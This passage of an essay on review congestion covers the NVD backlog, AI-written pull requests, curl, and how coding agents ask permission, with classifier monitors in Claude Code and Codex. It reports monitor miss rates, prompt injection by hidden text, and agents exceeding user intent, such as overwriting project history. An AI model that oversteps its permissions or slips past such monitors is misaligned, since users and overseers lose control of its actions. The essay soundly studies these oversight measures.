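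Submissions to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year (NIST, 2026). Analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but couldn't clear a backlog that had been building since early 2024. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year before. That is close to the average growth since 2020, so AI tools had not yet sped up growth much, and the backlog mostly has older causes. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) predicts that AI will add to it.

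In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every vulnerability entry. Analysts now prioritize certain entries, including flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and flaws in critical software. NIST labels the rest "Lowest Priority" and sets no date for enriching them. It also moved the backlog of entries published before March 2026 to "Not Scheduled", and analysts will return to those only as resources allow.

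Two of the other changes save time without lowering the quality of individual analyses. NIST no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the submitting organisation has supplied one, or reanalyses enriched entries after someone modifies them.

Users can email to request analysis of a neglected entry. These requests form a separate small queue with no promised response time, and users have to know that an entry matters before they can ask about it. By default, the entry appears in the database without analysis, so a security team that relies on the product list or NIST's score may not realise that the vulnerability affects them.

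### Code changes written with AI

Inside a company, a developer usually submits a code change as a *pull request*, which waits until a colleague approves it. AI can increase the number of pull requests and the amount of code in each. According to Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that, among business customers who have adopted the agent, people who let it work without asking for permission at each step produce about 25% more pull requests than others. If a team's reviewers are busy 80% of the time and the changes stay the same size, 25% more pull requests brings utilisation to 100%.

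This comparison doesn't show that the setting caused the difference, because the most productive developers may be the most likely to choose it. Anthropic also gives no figures for how long the extra changes waited, how many a colleague read, or how many later caused faults. Companies could measure all of these by introducing an agent to some teams a few months before others. They would need to track faults long enough to include rework.

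Some companies have added an AI reviewer to this queue. At OpenAI, which sells the coding agent Codex, an AI system reviews every internal pull request. The company designed it to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss some faults, because developers ignore a reviewer that is often wrong. This is sensible if a person still reads the change. But if people treat the absence of a warning as approval, the faults that the system misses will be merged with the change.

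curl's experience suggests that people and AI find different faults. Stenberg thinks human reviewers are much better overall, and a person decides on every change that goes into curl. But once people can find nothing more in a complicated change, the AI reviewers often still find a problem or two, and most of these are worth fixing. An organisation that replaces one kind of reviewer with the other would lose some of that benefit.

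In October curl also responded to a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests from outside contributors, some of whom didn't seem to understand the code their agents had written. The project now lets each person have only two pull requests open at once. By Little's law, a contributor whose changes wait four days on average can submit at most one every two days. If the wait grows to ten days, the limit falls to one every five. The cap doesn't limit the number of contributors, but it becomes stricter for each of them as the queue lengthens. arXiv's limit on active submissions works in the same way.

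### How an agent asks for permission

In a coding agent, the model repeatedly proposes actions, such as running a command or changing a file, and the software around it checks each one against a set of rules. If the rules allow the action, it goes ahead. Otherwise the agent pauses and shows the user a prompt. The user can refuse the action or approve it once. Claude Code and Codex also let the user approve that type of action for longer, so that the prompt doesn't come back. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an approval that lasts for the session.

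By default, Claude Code originally asked for permission before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Codex instead works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, and asks only when an action would reach outside it, for example by using the network.

If nobody answers a prompt, the action doesn't happen. This default is less safe than it looks, because the reviewer is also the person who wants the work done. Every minute spent on a prompt delays the reviewer's own project, and there may be hundreds of prompts a day. In Bartolucci and Vivo's terms, the person who decides how carefully to check also bears the congestion cost.

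Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August announcement. Most commands are harmless, so these rates alone don't prove carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

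The testers worked on a practice project, and people may be more careful when a mistake could damage their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its alternative, a *classifier* (a second AI model that judges the agent's actions), was better. Still, a sevenfold difference is hard to explain by low stakes alone. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved, and missed only six that the testers had caught.

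### Switching the prompts off

Many users had stopped reading permission prompts before Anthropic replaced them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that manual approval was the default, so some of this shift may just be people changing the settings to suit them.

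Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may have switched to a different kind of oversight, watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This can work well for a mistake that unfolds over several minutes, but an interruption comes too late if a command has already deleted a database.

Others kept the prompts but wrote rules so broad that the prompts offered little protection. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule to allow some commands automatically, and many of these rules covered any Python program, which can do nearly anything on a computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff.

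Both companies replaced the prompts with AI review. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August. Auto mode doesn't check file reads, because they change nothing, or code edits within the project, because the user can undo them. A classifier reviews every other action. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve something dangerous.

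When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present. Denial is therefore the default, as Besanson recommends for purchasing agents, but only for actions that the classifier has flagged as suspicious.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, leaves very little for people to do. In an illustration from Trębacz and colleagues, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. Auto-review approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. The agent finds another way to proceed in four of those cases and asks the user in three. At 20 seconds a prompt, the user would spend one minute on those three, compared with four hours to review all 720.

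The weak point is that the software approves some actions it should refuse. Auto-review refused 90% of test actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and 99% of those in which hidden text had hijacked the agent. Anthropic's classifier did worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had done something the user didn't want. It let through nine (17%), though with so few cases the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of these misses, it correctly identified the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

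The classifier also did better in records of actual use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, the flagged sessions aren't typical, and an AI model graded the harm. The evidence is good enough to conclude that the classifier is safer than a user who clicks through prompts, but not that it is safer than a careful reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

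### Caps and planted errors

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), warns that agents may saturate oversight faster than people can intervene. One remedy is to cap the number of decisions each reviewer makes. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that a break or a change of reviewer well before the fiftieth prompt would help. But a cap alone wouldn't be enough, because people approved five out of six dangerous commands even at the start of a session.

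A cap works better with a filter that removes routine prompts, so that the few decisions left deserve attention. An operator could also ask reviewers to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. Some of the plan rejections are matters of taste, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how well people detect danger, but it shows that they read the plans.

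Any cap on reviews needs a rule for the requests above it. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and its reviewer can consider 30, the other 70 have to wait, go to another person, or get the default outcome. If the default is approval, no one reviews 70% of the agent's requests.

Planted errors let an operator check whether a cap is working. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day and the software adds a fake one for every 50. After 20 working days, the developer has seen 40 fakes. Someone who catches 14% of them will have refused about six, and someone who catches half about 20, so the operator can easily tell the two apart. The fakes add only 2% to the workload, far less than the one in three in Epping and colleagues' experiment, because they are meant to measure attention instead of correcting for bias.

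Anthropic's study shows how to plant test cases safely. The testers saw a dangerous command, but the software never ran it, whatever they answered. Planting errors in code is riskier, since someone has to make sure the error is removed if the reviewer approves the change. Planted reports would make little sense for a volunteer project such as curl, because reviewing them would take hours the project lacks.

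### Outsiders and insiders

Two of these cases fit the pattern of people refusing outsiders' submissions while approving their own AI's requests. curl stopped accepting submissions from outsiders for a month, and Claude Code users approve 97% of their agents' permission requests.

Other cases don't fit this pattern. The NVD publishes entries from hundreds of outside organisations even when nobody has analysed them. Users reject a large share of their own agents' plans. curl kept helping its paying customers in July, which suggests that the relationship matters as well as whether the sender is an outsider. curl also invited Anthropic's scan, but rejected the label "vulnerability" for 40 of the 45 findings.

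The consequences of each kind of mistake, and who bears them, seem to explain more about how these reviewers behave. When curl ignores a report, it immediately saves hours of work, while any harm is uncertain and falls mostly on users. Some of that harm would also reach the project, whose reputation and support contracts depend on secure releases, so Stenberg reopened the queue and keeps assessing reports. A developer who refuses an agent's request loses time immediately, while the damage from approving a bad one is rare and may never appear.

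An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* behaves as this explanation predicts. He uses auto mode for all his own coding, with three or four sessions running at once. But when he has Claude Code review a colleague's pull request, he turns the permission prompts back on and reads each review himself. The reviewer and the AI are the same in both cases, and only the person who would have to deal with a mistake differs.
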